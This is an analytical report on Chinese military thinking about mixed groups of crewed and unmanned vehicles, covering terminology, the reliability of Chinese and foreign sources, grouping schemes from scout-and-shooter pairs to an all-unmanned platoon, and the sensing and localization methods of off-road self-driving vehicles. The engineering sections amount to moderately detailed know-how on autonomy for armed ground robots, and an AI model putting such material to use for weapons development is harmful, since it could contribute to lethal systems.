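# Mixed groups of crewed and unmanned vehicles in Chinese military thinking, and the role of self-driving systems in them

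## What Chinese writers mean by human-machine groups, and how far their texts can be trusted

To Chinese military writers, a mixed group is a combination of soldiers or crewed vehicles with unmanned vehicles that share one task and one commander. The unmanned vehicles may have wheels, tracks, legs or rotors. The group counts as mixed whether a soldier steers each unmanned vehicle by radio or the vehicle's own sensors and software do part of the driving. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has shown such groups in several public drills since 2025.

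Suppose such a group has to search a street. A crewed armoured vehicle stops short of the corner with the commander and two operators inside. A small drone goes up to look over the roofs. Two unmanned vehicles drive down the street, the first with cameras and the second, some way behind, with a machine gun. The operators watch the pictures, the commander decides what to do about a figure in a window, and the infantry get out only when the machines have drawn fire or met none. The example is invented, but it resembles what Chinese media report. In CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026), a short item from state television's international channel, drones and robots lead the breach and assault in a mock city while soldiers work alongside them. *解放军某基地某部开展有人、无人应急处突协同演练* (刘, 朱 and colleagues, 2026), a video report on a PLA counter-terrorism team, reduces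 the sequence to a slogan: unmanned scouting first, then a precise assault by people, then joint clearing.

### Four terms that English tends to merge

Chinese writers have several expressions for people and machines working together. Translators often turn all of them into "human-machine teaming", even though they refer to different subjects.

Human-machine integration (人机结合) and human-machine fusion (人机融合) mostly concern people and command software. Iida provides a good sample of this literature in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies that draws largely on the army's newspaper, PLA Daily. It quotes a group of Chinese writers, Xu Chunlei and colleagues, who predicted a "command brain" that does not involve vehicles. They described today's command software as an external tool that gathers and passes on information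 for the commander. Future software, they predicted, would merge with the commander's own thinking, and the two would decide jointly.

Human-machine coordination (人机协同) refers to platforms that fight side by side. Iida distinguishes it from joint decision-making, since an army could be far ahead in one and have made no progress in the other. Training reports usually use a related term, manned-unmanned teaming (有人/无人协同), and apply it broadly. According to China Military Online's *New 8x8 Wheeled Armored Vehicles Engage in Combat Training* (2026), an armoured infantry company went to the Gobi Desert to improve its "manned-unmanned coordination". The equipment named is a new crewed infantry fighting vehicle and some drones. The term can therefore describe a crewed vehicle working with a drone, so its use in a headline is not evidence that ground robots were involved.

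Mixed grouping (混合编组) is the closest to an organisational term, since it describes what a commander puts into a force, but it too is used loosely. Global Times' *China-Laos ‘Peace Train-2026’ drills feature first systematic use* (2026) describes a medical rescue exercise entering its "mixed-formation joint training phase". The phrase names a stage of the exercise, and the article does not make clear whether the phase mixes people with machines or Chinese teams with Lao ones.

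None of the four terms specifies how much freedom the machine has. Chinese writers classify that separately, by whether a person is in, on or outside the loop.

No authoritative public text defines any of these names as a standing unit with a set strength and equipment list. The PLA does not publish its tables of organisation, so an experimental company could exist without outsiders knowing. But much of the theory suggests that these groups would not be fixed units. In *关注无人精确毁伤作战*, a PLA Daily article on precision attack by unmanned forces, 王 and 闫 (2026) tell commanders to abandon fixed groupings. Software would instead track targets and the state of each platform, then assemble and reassemble unmanned forces during the fight. The "Unmanned Land Combat Formation" in CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025) refers to a block of vehicles in the parade, not a military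 unit.

### The brigade and the war it prepares for

If mixed groups enter regular service on land, they will mostly serve in the combined arms brigade, the main fighting unit of the PLA ground force. In *PLA Bets on Combined-Arms Brigade as Its Maneuver Workhorse*, the US Army analyst Salisbury (2025) counts 78 such brigades in 13 group armies, each with roughly 4,500 to 5,000 people. Light brigades include mountain and air assault troops, medium brigades use wheeled armoured vehicles, and heavy brigades use tracked ones. A heavy brigade has four battalions of tanks and mechanised infantry, plus reconnaissance, artillery, air defence and support battalions, with engineers in one of the support battalions. Salisbury lists no unmanned ground unit among them. He expects drones at every level from squad to brigade, but admits that outsiders don't know how many or which types.

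Brigade commanders already assemble forces for particular tasks. 曾, 张 and 王 (2026), in *合成旅旅长导调联合演练*, describe a drill in central China in which a brigade commander and his staff directed air force, army aviation and logistics elements around a single combined arms battalion. Higher headquarters only watched and assessed. No officer of this level had run such an exercise at that training base before. A mixed group would probably form the same way, with machines attached to a battalion or company for a job, which may be part of why no text defines one.

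These brigades are told to prepare for "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争). Chinese theorists classify wars by their dominant technology: first mechanised war, then "informatized" war, where networks and information decide the outcome, and then intelligentized war, which rests mainly on AI. The government wrote only of informatization in its 2015 defence white paper, but in 2019 it added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon", as Iida points out. Some writers see the new form as a break as large as the arrival of gunpowder, while others call it the highest stage of informatized war. Most expect unmanned systems to take over much of the fighting at the front, with people further back.

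Orders from Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission that commands the PLA, have sustained interest in the idea. In October 2017 he called for faster "military intelligentization", and his report to the next Party Congress asked for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper ran a series explaining to sailors what he meant, and one article from it, *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), is available in English. It is less clear what "intelligentization" commits anyone to. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, read 52 Chinese articles from the three years after Xi's first call. They found that most never define the term and concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of it.

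### From a remotely driven tank to the 2025 parade

CNA, an American research organisation, reports in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) that China has tested uncrewed platforms since the 1960s, though for most of that time it lagged well behind the leading military powers. Aircraft got most of the attention. The public record on ground vehicles is sparse until the mid-2010s, when Major General Xu Hang, president of the PLA's academy for armoured forces engineering, told visiting reporters that the army had started to explore how to refit its armoured vehicles as unmanned ones. There was no unmanned tank yet, he said, but computers would gradually replace people at the controls, according to the trade publication Army Technology. A month earlier, the state arms maker China North Industries Group (Norinco) had opened the country's first research centre for unmanned ground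 vehicles. Its deputy director said Chinese engineers had built some military models, but conceded that the PLA used none of them.

Chinese state television later showed the refit. Shephard Media's *China explores unmanned tank technology* describes footage of a soldier jerkily driving a Type 59 tank, a 1950s design, from a short distance away. The soldier used a free-standing console with a steering wheel, two screens and a mouse, and extra antennas on the tank's hull carried the signals. The footage shows only remote driving, with no sign that the tank chose its own path.

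Smaller, purpose-built machines reached the troops first. *淺析中共地面無人戰鬥車發展對我防衛作戰之啟示*, by the Taiwanese army officers 林 and 林, traces the Sharp Claw series, which appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2014. Sharp Claw 1 is a tracked robot of 120 kilograms with a machine gun and a control range of about one kilometre. In April 2020 the PLA's Eastern Theater Command gave the first official confirmation, on social media, that an unmanned reconnaissance and combat vehicle was in army service. By the 2021 show Norinco had the VU-T10, a tracked vehicle whose 30-millimetre cannon and two anti-tank missiles give it nearly the firepower of a crewed infantry fighting vehicle several times its size. The officers see purpose-built chassis displacing converted vehicles because a design without a crew needs no crew space or onboard controls.

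They also describe unmanned versions of the Lynx, a light all-terrain vehicle, that keep the seats and steering gear for two drivers. The drivers take the vehicle to the edge of the battle area, get out, hide and send it forward by radio control. The designers kept human drivers for the long approach because they still handle rough country better than the software does. 林 and 林 say that China is also testing old Type 59 tanks and Type 63 amphibious tanks converted to run with AI on board, which could land on a Taiwanese beach ahead of the main force and absorb anti-tank missiles.

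According to the same study, PLA troops in Tibet had 88 Sharp Claws and 120 Mule-200 carriers in 2022. The numbers are oddly exact and appear in the study's summary without a footnote, so they are best taken as a report that some vehicles went there.

By 2025 the Chinese military was using unmanned ground vehicles in training and showing them on parade. In August that year state television showed Type 08 infantry fighting vehicles, soldiers on foot and rocket-carrying unmanned vehicles in one assault drill. Army Recognition's *China demonstrates FPV controlled ground drones armed with rocket launchers* identifies the controls as first-person view, meaning that an operator drives by the picture from the vehicle's camera. Wheeled, tracked and four-legged machines appeared in the Beijing parade in September. One of them, the ZRY222, appeared in training footage the following January, according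 to Army Recognition's *Chinese ground units test ZRY222 rocket armed unmanned ground vehicle*, so at least that vehicle was not only for display. But people were still driving the unmanned vehicles in the August drill, about a decade after Xu Hang's remark about computers at the controls.

### How much weight the sources bear

Chinese texts on this subject vary widely in authority, and a reader who treats them alike will get a false picture of the PLA. The ranking below orders sources by how well they show what the PLA has decided as an institution.

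The most authoritative Chinese texts are the defence white papers, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issues, and the *Science of Military Strategy*, a book-length statement of doctrine whose 2013 edition came from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Their wording is careful, and a new phrase usually means that a debate has been settled, but they contain little about mixed groups. In an April 2025 paper for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, Chen and Stewart found praise for unmanned warfare in the most authoritative texts but almost nothing about the machines' autonomy or about who commands them and how. They also judged the PLA's adoption of teaming and swarm tactics (many unmanned vehicles coordinating with one another) to be uneven, and in places unverified in practice. The lack of authoritative material on autonomy and command is the most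 important limit on the subject, because anyone who wants to know what a Chinese unmanned vehicle may do without human approval has to rely on the opinions of less authoritative writers.

Those writers publish in *China Military Science*, the academy's journal, and in PLA Daily. Most are serving officers or staff at military colleges. Three quarters of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read came from outlets tied to the PLA, but the two warn that the ideas may not be official policy. The writers disagree too openly for their ideas to be official policy. Most want people to stay in command, while a minority expect machines to replace them completely.

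Theory articles can still show what the PLA lacks, because they consist largely of exhortation, and writers usually urge what has not yet been done. 王 and 闫 urge the PLA to unify its data links and break down the barriers between unmanned forces of different services, so the links are probably not unified and the barriers probably remain. Similarly, *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (2026), an essay in PLA Daily (解放军报), presents building unmanned forces as a matter of rebuilding organisation and habits of thought along with technology, which suggests that the PLA has not yet adapted.

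News reports in the same paper follow a different convention. They admit problems, but usually ones that have since been fixed. In the account by 曾 and colleagues, a brigade commander says that in one earlier drill the units had different standards for calling in fire and for timing aircraft, and misunderstood each other almost throughout. The article credits the reforms with solving this. Admissions of current problems are rarer and more informative. In April 2026 PLA Daily described a deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army who stayed late over mine-clearing machines to sort out coordination problems between crewed and uncrewed systems. *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila, reads the story as a sign of real trouble in how the PLA tests, buys and fields equipment. That seems fair, since PLA Daily had no need to mention the problems.

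Engineering papers rank third as evidence of intent, since a laboratory can publish a method that the army never adopts. They are much better evidence of what a machine can physically do than anything in PLA Daily, because an engineer normally has to state the vehicle, the terrain and the error. A reader can also see at once whether the test was in the field or in simulation.

State television and arms fairs are the least reliable of these sources. Footage is decent evidence that a vehicle exists and moves, and it sometimes shows details the narrator leaves out, such as the steering wheel in the Type 59 film. The commentary is weaker evidence. CGTN told viewers of the 2025 parade that the ground vehicles could move independently and work flexibly in groups, but appearing in a parade demonstrates neither ability.

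Exhibitors at arms fairs also have a motive to sell. In *在珠海航展近距离观摩“钢铁洪流”作战新模式*, 马 (2026) describes watching a mixed group stage a mock assault at the Zhuhai show in December 2026. An armoured command vehicle sent out unmanned scouts, which released a drone. Unmanned gun vehicles, crewed tanks and finally a pack of robot wolves (armed or load-carrying four-legged robots) then took the position. This is the fullest picture of a mixed ground group in Chinese media, but it was a scripted performance for potential buyers, and the tanks carried the names Norinco gives its export models. 马 acknowledges that beating the enemy's drones took one pass at the show but would normally take repeated rounds of probing and strikes.

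Readers without Chinese rely on foreign analysts to select much of what they see. Salisbury writes for American soldiers under the motto "Know the Enemy", and 林 and 林 want Taiwan to buy more anti-tank weapons, so neither source has much reason to understate what the PLA can do. The broad surveys are more reliable, and the newest is more sober because it draws on more material. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. They found many PLA decision-makers beginning to accept that bringing AI into the force will be hard and may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

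## How crewed and unmanned vehicles are grouped and share the work

In most Chinese designs for a mixed group, unmanned vehicles take the exposed positions while people make the decisions. In an advertisement for the Indo Defence arms fair in Jakarta, Norinco (2022) said that crewed systems contribute mobility, firepower and human decision-making, while unmanned ones contribute endurance and "zero-fatality". The designs differ over which vehicles go first, which ones fire and how far back the people stay. Chinese theorists developed several of these arrangements for aircraft, and some of them work poorly on the ground.

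### The machine finds and the crew fires

In the simplest arrangement, an unmanned vehicle goes forward, finds a target and sends back the target's position and a picture of it. A person in the crewed vehicle decides whether to attack. The crewed vehicle then fires from a place the enemy has not noticed, and the unmanned one stays to see whether the shot hit.

The reasoning behind this division of work comes from air combat. *有人/无人机智能协同* (吕, 冉 and colleagues, 2024), a review of how crewed and unmanned aircraft can work together, starts from the problem that a crewed aircraft on a stealthy mission must keep silent or enemy radar may find it early. Switching on its own radar can reveal its position, but leaving it off limits what the pilot can detect. A drone has nobody aboard to protect, so it can do the sensing and take the risk of being found.

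On land, artillery can adopt mixed groups most easily. Norinco offers to link drones to 155-millimetre guns and to the SR5, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Gun crews rarely see their targets, so they have long depended on a forward observer, a soldier who gets close enough to watch the shells land and radio corrections. A drone can do that job with little change to the rest of the procedure, and because it flies, it doesn't need a system for driving across country.

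Pairing a tank with an unmanned ground scout is harder, since tank gunners mostly shoot at what they can see. If the scout finds a missile team behind a farmhouse, the crew has to either drive to where the gunner has a view, which exposes the tank, or pass the target to a weapon that can fire over the farmhouse. The scout also sees much less than an aircraft does, and a ditch can stop it. The US Army encountered the same difference when it tried robots in a tank formation at Fort Benning. Defense News' *US Army tackles teaming robots and ground forces on battlefield* (2017) called teaming on the ground far more complicated than teaming in the air, because the terrain is so varied and the threats so numerous. Driving software has improved a lot since 2017, but obstacles such as hedges still block a ground scout's view.

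### The machine opens the way and the crew follows

An unmanned vehicle can also do the dangerous job itself, most clearly in mine clearing. It enters the suspected area, destroys the mines or pushes them aside, and leaves a path for crewed vehicles to drive through. In its coverage of the September 2025 parade, CGTN (2025) also showed an unmanned submarine setting off a mine to clear the way for a crewed vessel. Xu Kewang, an officer from the parade's team of unmanned ground vehicles, told the channel that new anti-mine vessels could find and destroy such threats by themselves, reducing the risk to soldiers.

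Land forces may divide the task differently. PLA Daily did not name the equipment in its story about the troubled mine-clearing machines. Takshashila infers that it was probably a set of autonomous ground vehicles, with crewed vehicles handling detection and communications while the unmanned ones cleared the mines. If so, people kept much of the detection work and handed over only the most dangerous part. The machines reportedly also had trouble communicating in complex terrain.

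A path through a minefield on land is also narrow, so a robot that breaks down there may block every vehicle behind it, probably within range of the people who laid the mines. At sea, a ship can often steer around a broken-down minesweeping robot.

In the assault version, armed robots lead. During the August 2025 drill, they advanced on fortified positions ahead of the infantry and crewed armour to hit the defenders or suppress them until the soldiers arrived. According to Defense Magazine's *China's strategic leap*, the operators wore goggles and steered the vehicles with hand controllers from protected positions.

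Unmanned vehicles can operate close to soldiers. In the January 2026 footage, the tracked ZRY222 moved alongside the infantry while its operators sat in a nearby vehicle. Army Recognition's analyst suggests that it could enter an exposed lane first, draw fire and reveal where the defenders are, with the riflemen "a few steps further back". This would help the riflemen, but they would still have to fight. The ZRY222 appears to carry only four rockets, so the squad would have little time to use the opening before someone had to reload the vehicle.

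### Escorts around a crewed command vehicle

A third arrangement surrounds one crewed vehicle with several unmanned ones with different jobs. Scouts go ahead, and decoys show themselves so that the enemy turns on its radars or wastes its missiles. Attackers strike whatever the enemy has revealed. Escorts stay close to protect the commander, who assigns new tasks as the situation changes.

Grouping crewed and unmanned vehicles is an air force idea, and its usual form is the wingman drone, which flies with a crewed fighter and supports it. Wingmen were among the aircraft in the 2025 parade. The official description, issued by the state news agency Xinhua and printed in Guiyang Evening News (2025), credits the air team with coordinating autonomously. *有人/无人机协同作战* (张, 李 and colleagues, 2024), another review of aircraft teaming, attributes the appeal to the way the two kinds of aircraft combine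 their effects and cover each other's weaknesses.

A pilot stays in the group because an unmanned platform may not respond well to an unfamiliar environment or a new kind of attack. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) draws on articles in Chinese technical journals whose writers worry that China's autonomous systems are tactically inflexible. People bring experience, intuition and initiative. On this reasoning, the crewed aircraft guards against the limits of today's software, and the case for it weakens as the software improves.

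The mock assault at the 2026 Zhuhai show, which included a crewed command vehicle, is the closest public Chinese equivalent on the ground. The US Army has described something similar. Army Recognition cites a Congressional research brief that describes robots serving as "scouts" and "escorts" for crewed vehicles, guarding the flanks and deterring ambushes.

Maintaining radio links and using decoys are both harder on the ground than in the air. An aircraft usually has a clear radio path to its wingmen, but hills and buildings can block the signal between a command vehicle and its robots. The commander may then have to move closer, within range of the weapons the robots were supposed to face. Army Recognition reports that this happened to Russia in Syria, where unreliable links to the Uran-9, an armed robot vehicle, effectively forced its operators closer than they had planned. A small drone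 can imitate a large aircraft on radar, but a ground decoy has to fool a camera or a soldier's eyes, perhaps from a few hundred metres, so it may be able to do no more than draw fire.

### Mothership warfare

Chinese writers also describe "mothership warfare" (舰群战, whose first character means "warship"), in which a large carrier, most easily pictured as a ship or aircraft, releases small unmanned vehicles near the enemy. The small vehicles carry little fuel or battery power, so the carrier makes the long approach for them and releases them from outside the range of the enemy's weapons. They spread out to search or attack, and send back what they find. The survivors return to the carrier, or the crew abandons them.

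On land, the carrier would also compensate for the low speed of small robots. The robot wolves in CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026) have a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, so an armoured column on a road would soon leave them behind. A carrier could take over the long approach, which human drivers still handle in some versions of the Lynx.

*PLA's Unmanned Warfare Trajectory from 2019 to 2025 Military Parade* (Narang, 2025), a monograph by a retired Indian brigadier, raises the possibility that the crewed Type 100 support vehicle, which accompanies the PLA's new Type 100 tank, could carry unmanned combat vehicles. The evidence is thin and consists mainly of an older concept by Mao Ming, chief designer of the Type 99 tank, for two joined vehicles, one of which would support the other and have unmanned vehicles with it. Users of an internet forum noticed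 that the new pair resembled this concept. The official description in Guiyang Evening News gives the tank and support vehicle such tasks as deep assault, city fighting and guiding the fire of other forces, but does not mention carrying unmanned vehicles.

Drones are a more likely cargo than tracked robots because they take up less room and need no ramp. Narang, again citing Chinese websites, lists scouting and bombing drones as an option for the support vehicle. The unmanned scouts at Zhuhai that released a drone were also small drone carriers, though they had no crew.

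### Adding machines to existing units

Actual designs for land forces combine these arrangements, and most begin with an existing unit. Norinco sells its teaming system at three levels. At the platform level, a crewed vehicle such as the VT4 tank gets its own drones and unmanned ground vehicles, so its crew can see and hit targets farther away. At the weapon-system level, the system pairs artillery with drones. At the level of troops, whole units of various sizes receive unmanned equipment and fight together using one shared network.

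Each level requires the buyer to change more. A tank crew can learn to use a drone without anyone else changing much, but the third level means reorganising a unit, and the advertisement is vaguest about this. It doesn't specify how many machines a company would get, who would operate them or who would lose a job to make room. It gives more detail about the software, which would recognise, identify and designate targets and help to allocate them, while people make the decisions. The VT4 and SR5 are export products, so the text is weak evidence of how the PLA will organise itself.

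The September 2025 parade is better evidence on that point, because Xinhua's text is an official statement of what the vehicles are for. According to that text, as printed in Guiyang Evening News, the unmanned land combat team came mostly from the 71st Group Army and had three main kinds of vehicle. One kind scouts, strikes and assaults. Another clears mines and explosives and opens passages. The third carries ammunition, supplies and equipment for an infantry squad and evacuates the wounded when necessary.

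Only the squad vehicle is described as having a precise place in a group. According to the text, it forms a squad combat unit with the infantry, which in effect makes it a member of the squad. The other two kinds are described only as fitting into the existing combat system. That wording suggests that the PLA plans, at least for now, to spread the vehicles among its present units rather than gather them in a separate robot force. The heading nonetheless announces a "new breakthrough" in crewed and unmanned forces fighting together on land.

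The Chinese and English accounts also differ on the land team's autonomy. Xinhua's Chinese text describes the sea team as detecting and identifying targets autonomously and the air team as coordinating autonomously, but it makes no such claim for the land team. In English, CGTN's *Information warfare, unmanned combat groups inspected in V-Day parade* (2025) credited the land vehicles with independent movement and "intelligent maneuvers". The Chinese wording fits the drills better, since people were steering the robots in them. An omission from a caption-length text is weak evidence, but it is consistent with land being harder for machines than sea or air.

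Simple jobs need less autonomy than an assault does. The Taiwanese officers 林 and 林 describe unmanned vehicles guarding a camp in peacetime. The operator sets a patrol route and the vehicle follows it. This group consists of a guard post and a patrolling vehicle, and it needs no new tactics.

### Robots inside the assault team

Inside a building, soldiers can't stay far behind the robots, because a cleared room may not stay clear. Researchers at the Xi'an test centre of the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's leading research institution, addressed this problem in an August 2025 paper. According to Baptista's September 2026 report for Reuters, their scheme splits six "combat robots", which may be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, between two assault teams. The robots and ground troops then clear an enemy-held building together, floor by floor and room by room.

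The robots have moved from ahead of the team to within it, which makes their work harder. The researchers did not specify what weapons the robots would carry, under what rules they would fire or how they would deal with civilians. Soldiers in a street might keep a robot's machine gun pointed away from themselves, but in a corridor they may have to walk past it, and there may be civilians behind the next door.

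The type of robot also matters, since many wheeled vehicles cannot climb stairs. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that a humanoid's hands and feet could in theory let it move, climb and handle objects, but that robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper for scouting and carrying. A sensible version of the six-robot force would therefore probably contain few humanoids. The researchers modelled equipment they expected to exist within five to ten years, so their scheme does not show what a unit can do today.

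Robots can also share some of the work with each other. CGTN's 2026 wolf pack makes maps, exchanges information in real time and works with drones. Chinese state television has also described a pack in which one robot detects targets, a second fires a rifle at the targets passed to it, and a third carries about 20 kilograms of ammunition and supplies. The work is still divided between finder and shooter, but a machine now does the shooting while a person supervises the pack.

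### A platoon with nobody in it

One concept removes people from the front altogether, though the most detailed public description of it is second-hand. In *PLA Ground Forces news, pics and videos*, by78, a pseudonymous member of an English-language forum on the Chinese military, posted and summarised illustrations from a concept study of an unmanned platoon. The platoon has six ground vehicles: one for command, one for repair and recovery, two for fighting and two for fire support. Eight drones fly with them, each able to scout and attack, and all fourteen machines can communicate with one another.

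The human operators stay in the rear. The drones search together and attack the targets they can destroy themselves. When a target needs heavier fire, the drones send its position in real time to the ground vehicles, which engage it. All of these vehicles are uncrewed, and so is the platoon's command vehicle. The platoon also has a recovery vehicle, so soldiers do not have to go forward to fetch every robot that gets stuck. No vehicle is assigned to supply ammunition.

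According to the summary, the platoon acts more independently, fights longer, scouts better and spares soldiers psychological strain. The last claim is plausible, but the platoon might not need many fewer people, because an unmanned vehicle can still occupy a crew. Cranny-Evans, in *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles*, noticed that the people in a Norinco video worked together to operate a single vehicle, perhaps with one driving and another on the weapon. With two operators per vehicle, the platoon's six ground vehicles would need twelve people, plus any drone operators. Six tanks with crews of three need eighteen. The platoon would therefore get its people out of the line of fire but free only a third of them for other work, unless the software took over much of the driving.

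The study's origin is also a weak point, because the forum post gives no author or institution for it. The study should therefore count as a worked example of the idea, not as a PLA plan.

### From supporting part to main force

The unmanned platoon is an extreme form of an aim that Chinese writers state openly. In their paper for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, Chen and Stewart quote it as a move from "有人为主、无人为辅" (people as the main force, machines in support) to "无人为主、有人为辅" (machines as the main force, people in support). A July 2025 PLA Daily article, quoted by Baptista, expressed a similar hope for humanoid robots, saying their missions could evolve "from supporting combat toward primary combat".

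"Main" could mean the most numerous element or the one that does the decisive shooting. A force of two hundred drones and one crewed command vehicle is unmanned by the first measure, while a battery of crewed howitzers with a drone overhead is still a crewed force by the second, however good the drone is. Under either meaning, a commander could direct a force made up almost entirely of machines and still approve every shot, so the slogan alone is poor evidence that the PLA wants machines to decide for themselves.

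Popular Chinese websites take the aim much further. Narang collects their claims about an "intelligentized" combined arms brigade, in which a 200-drone swarm, 50 unmanned combat vehicles and a number of robot dogs lead the attack while soldiers act as "strategic chess players" in the rear. One article refers to a simulation in which such a brigade holds off three traditional heavy brigades. It says the new brigade responds seven times faster, but the times it gives from detection to firing are 12 minutes for the new brigade and "more than half an hour" for the old kind, a difference of about two and a half times if the half hour is taken literally. It also promises both "zero casualties" and a casualty rate 90 percent lower in the same sentence. Narang notes that no official source has confirmed the brigade and calls part of the material exaggerated propaganda, so the claims illustrate what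 enthusiasts expect but are a poor basis for estimating what the PLA has.

Nearly all these designs have a weakness at the end of the fight. Robots can find a position, draw its fire and damage it, but in most of the schemes soldiers in crewed vehicles must then enter it, deal with the survivors and hold the ground. A defender who understands this sequence can let the robots pass and save the best missiles for the crewed vehicles. Sending robots first would then delay some casualties without preventing them.

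Part of the proposed answer is to have machines take the last step too, as in the unmanned platoon and, alongside soldiers, the six-robot teams. This addresses the objection directly, but it depends on the least mature equipment. Baptista reports that humanoids use a lot of energy and remain unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. A tracked vehicle that reaches a building still can't search its upper floors.

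Better protection for the people who follow is a less ambitious goal and easier to achieve soon. Narang relays unofficial accounts that the Type 100 tank has an unmanned turret, with its crew of three in the hull, and a system that defends the vehicle against incoming weapons. The support vehicle reportedly needs a crew of only two. Operating vehicles remotely from cover also protects people, as long as the link holds at a useful distance.

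The more modest reply is that fewer casualties would be enough. If a robot reveals a machine gun that would otherwise have killed the first two soldiers through a gate, it is worth using even if the third soldier is still at risk. This seems the strongest defence of mixed groups as they exist now. It doesn't depend on machines becoming the main force or on achieving "zero-fatality" combat.

The table lists the main vehicles and schemes by role, position and controller. "Not stated" means the source gives no position or controller.

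| Vehicle type | Task | Position in the group | Controller | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone paired with artillery | Find targets for guns and rocket launchers | Away from the guns, over the target area | Not stated; people keep the decisions | Product for sale, Norinco |
| Unmanned vehicles with rocket or grenade launchers | Hit or suppress a fortified position | Ahead of infantry and crewed armour | Operators with goggles and hand controllers, under protection | Televised drill, Defense Magazine |
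| ZRY222 tracked robot | Short bursts of rocket fire for the infantry | Beside the infantry | Operators in a nearby vehicle | Televised training, Army Recognition |
| Mine-clearing vehicle | Clear mines and explosives, open a passage | Not stated; the task implies the front | Remote driving; independent movement also claimed | Parade, CGTN |
| Squad support vehicle | Carry ammunition and supplies, evacuate wounded | Within the infantry squad | Remote driving; independent movement also claimed | Parade, Guiyang Evening News and CGTN |
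| Unmanned Lynx | Various armed and unarmed tasks | Not stated | Apparently two people for one vehicle | Company video, Cranny-Evans |
| Camp patrol vehicle | Guard a base | Inside the camp | Operator sets the route, vehicle follows it | General description, 林 and 林 |
| Robot wolves | Map, carry weapons, strike | In a pack, working with drones | Not stated | State media presentation, CGTN |
| Six humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles | Clear a building room by room | Split between two assault teams, with soldiers | Not stated | Research model, Baptista |
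| Unmanned platoon of six vehicles and eight drones | Scout and attack without soldiers at the front | The whole front element | Operators in the rear | Concept study, by78 |

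## What the self-driving system does

Most mixed groups on land work only if an unmanned vehicle can cross open country and stop in the right place. Suppose a commander in a crewed vehicle behind a village sends an unmanned carrier to a squad two kilometres away. The carrier has to follow a farm track, cross a meadow of tall grass, get round a ditch and stop behind a hedge. If a soldier steers it by radio, it needs little more than cameras, a receiver and motors that work the controls. To drive itself, it needs a computer that, several times a second, measures the ground, locates the vehicle, works out which ground will bear the vehicle's weight, chooses a path and steers.

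### From the sensors to the wheels

Sensing turns raw readings into a picture of the surroundings. Cameras supply colour and texture. A lidar sweeps laser pulses around the vehicle and times their return to produce a cloud of points with exact distances. Software assigns the camera's colours to the points, combines several sweeps as the vehicle moves, and flattens the result into a map seen from above. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the National University of Defense Technology. Its map covers 60 by 60 metres in 20-centimetre squares, centred on the vehicle, so it reaches 30 metres ahead. The software analyses the map ten times a second.

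The meadow would spoil this picture. Grass stalks reflect laser pulses much as posts do. The near edge of a ditch hides the bottom, so the ditch appears as a patch with no points, as does the ground behind any bush. Dust and fog also reflect pulses, and mud on a lens blocks part of the view.

Engineers also have few recordings of bad conditions to train their software on. In *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) published what they believe is the largest off-road driving dataset. Several of them work at the Defense Innovation Institute in Beijing. About a quarter of the 57,808 frames show fog and nearly a quarter show darkness, but only 2 percent show mud. The team recorded all the frames from a Mazda passenger car, in stretches of about 100 metres. The car drove only over ground that an ordinary car can cross, while a tracked robot in combat would meet much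 worse terrain.

Next the software needs the vehicle's position and heading. In easy conditions it combines satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and with counts of how far the wheels have turned. Hills and trees can block the satellite signals, and an enemy can jam them. The computer then has to add up its own measured movements from the last known point, and the small errors accumulate. *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2026) shows this in a long spiral tunnel in Hebei province, where the position calculated from inertial and wheel sensors gradually left the true route after the signals stopped, most clearly in the curves. The tunnel road was paved. Off-road, the wheels also slip, which makes the wheel counts less accurate.

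One remedy is to store a satellite photograph on the vehicle. *Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching for UGV Localization* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also from the National University of Defense Technology, describes software that compares the vehicle's top-down map with patches of the photograph around its expected position. Colours match poorly because a track changes with the seasons, so the software compares how much each spot resembles the road the vehicle has just driven on. It starts with a hundred guesses at the position, scores how well the two images match at each one, and replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones.

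The team tested this in the mountains of northwest China in summer, autumn and winter. Over 5.2 kilometres, the average error was 24 metres with lidar and inertial sensors alone, and matching with the photograph cut it to 3.8 metres. At night, with infrared cameras, it was 2.4 metres. On a ten-kilometre run, the average error was 3.4 metres overall and 0.9 metres sideways. Sideways error matters most on a narrow track, so this is a good result. But these figures measure only how accurately the software located the vehicle, and the paper doesn't report that the vehicle used the estimated positions to steer itself.

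Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a visible trail, so it would help the carrier on the farm track but probably not in the meadow. On straight stretches, the position estimate tends to slide forwards or backwards because every part of the road looks alike. Detours also cause trouble, because the software prepares the satellite photograph along a route planned in advance. Shelling might cause trouble too if it changes the ground after the satellite took the photograph.

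The biggest difference between off-road and city driving is judging what ground is passable. The software gives every square of the map a difficulty score, low for firm track and high for a boulder. A system that calculates the score from shape alone will stop for tall grass and may treat smooth mud as passable. *PIVOT* (2026), a robotics paper with no evident military link, reports that a shape-only system drove just 12.3 percent of a grassy stretch by itself and needed a person to intervene three times. A system that also used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, drove all of it. In woods, the share driven without help rose from 22.7 to 92.6 percent.

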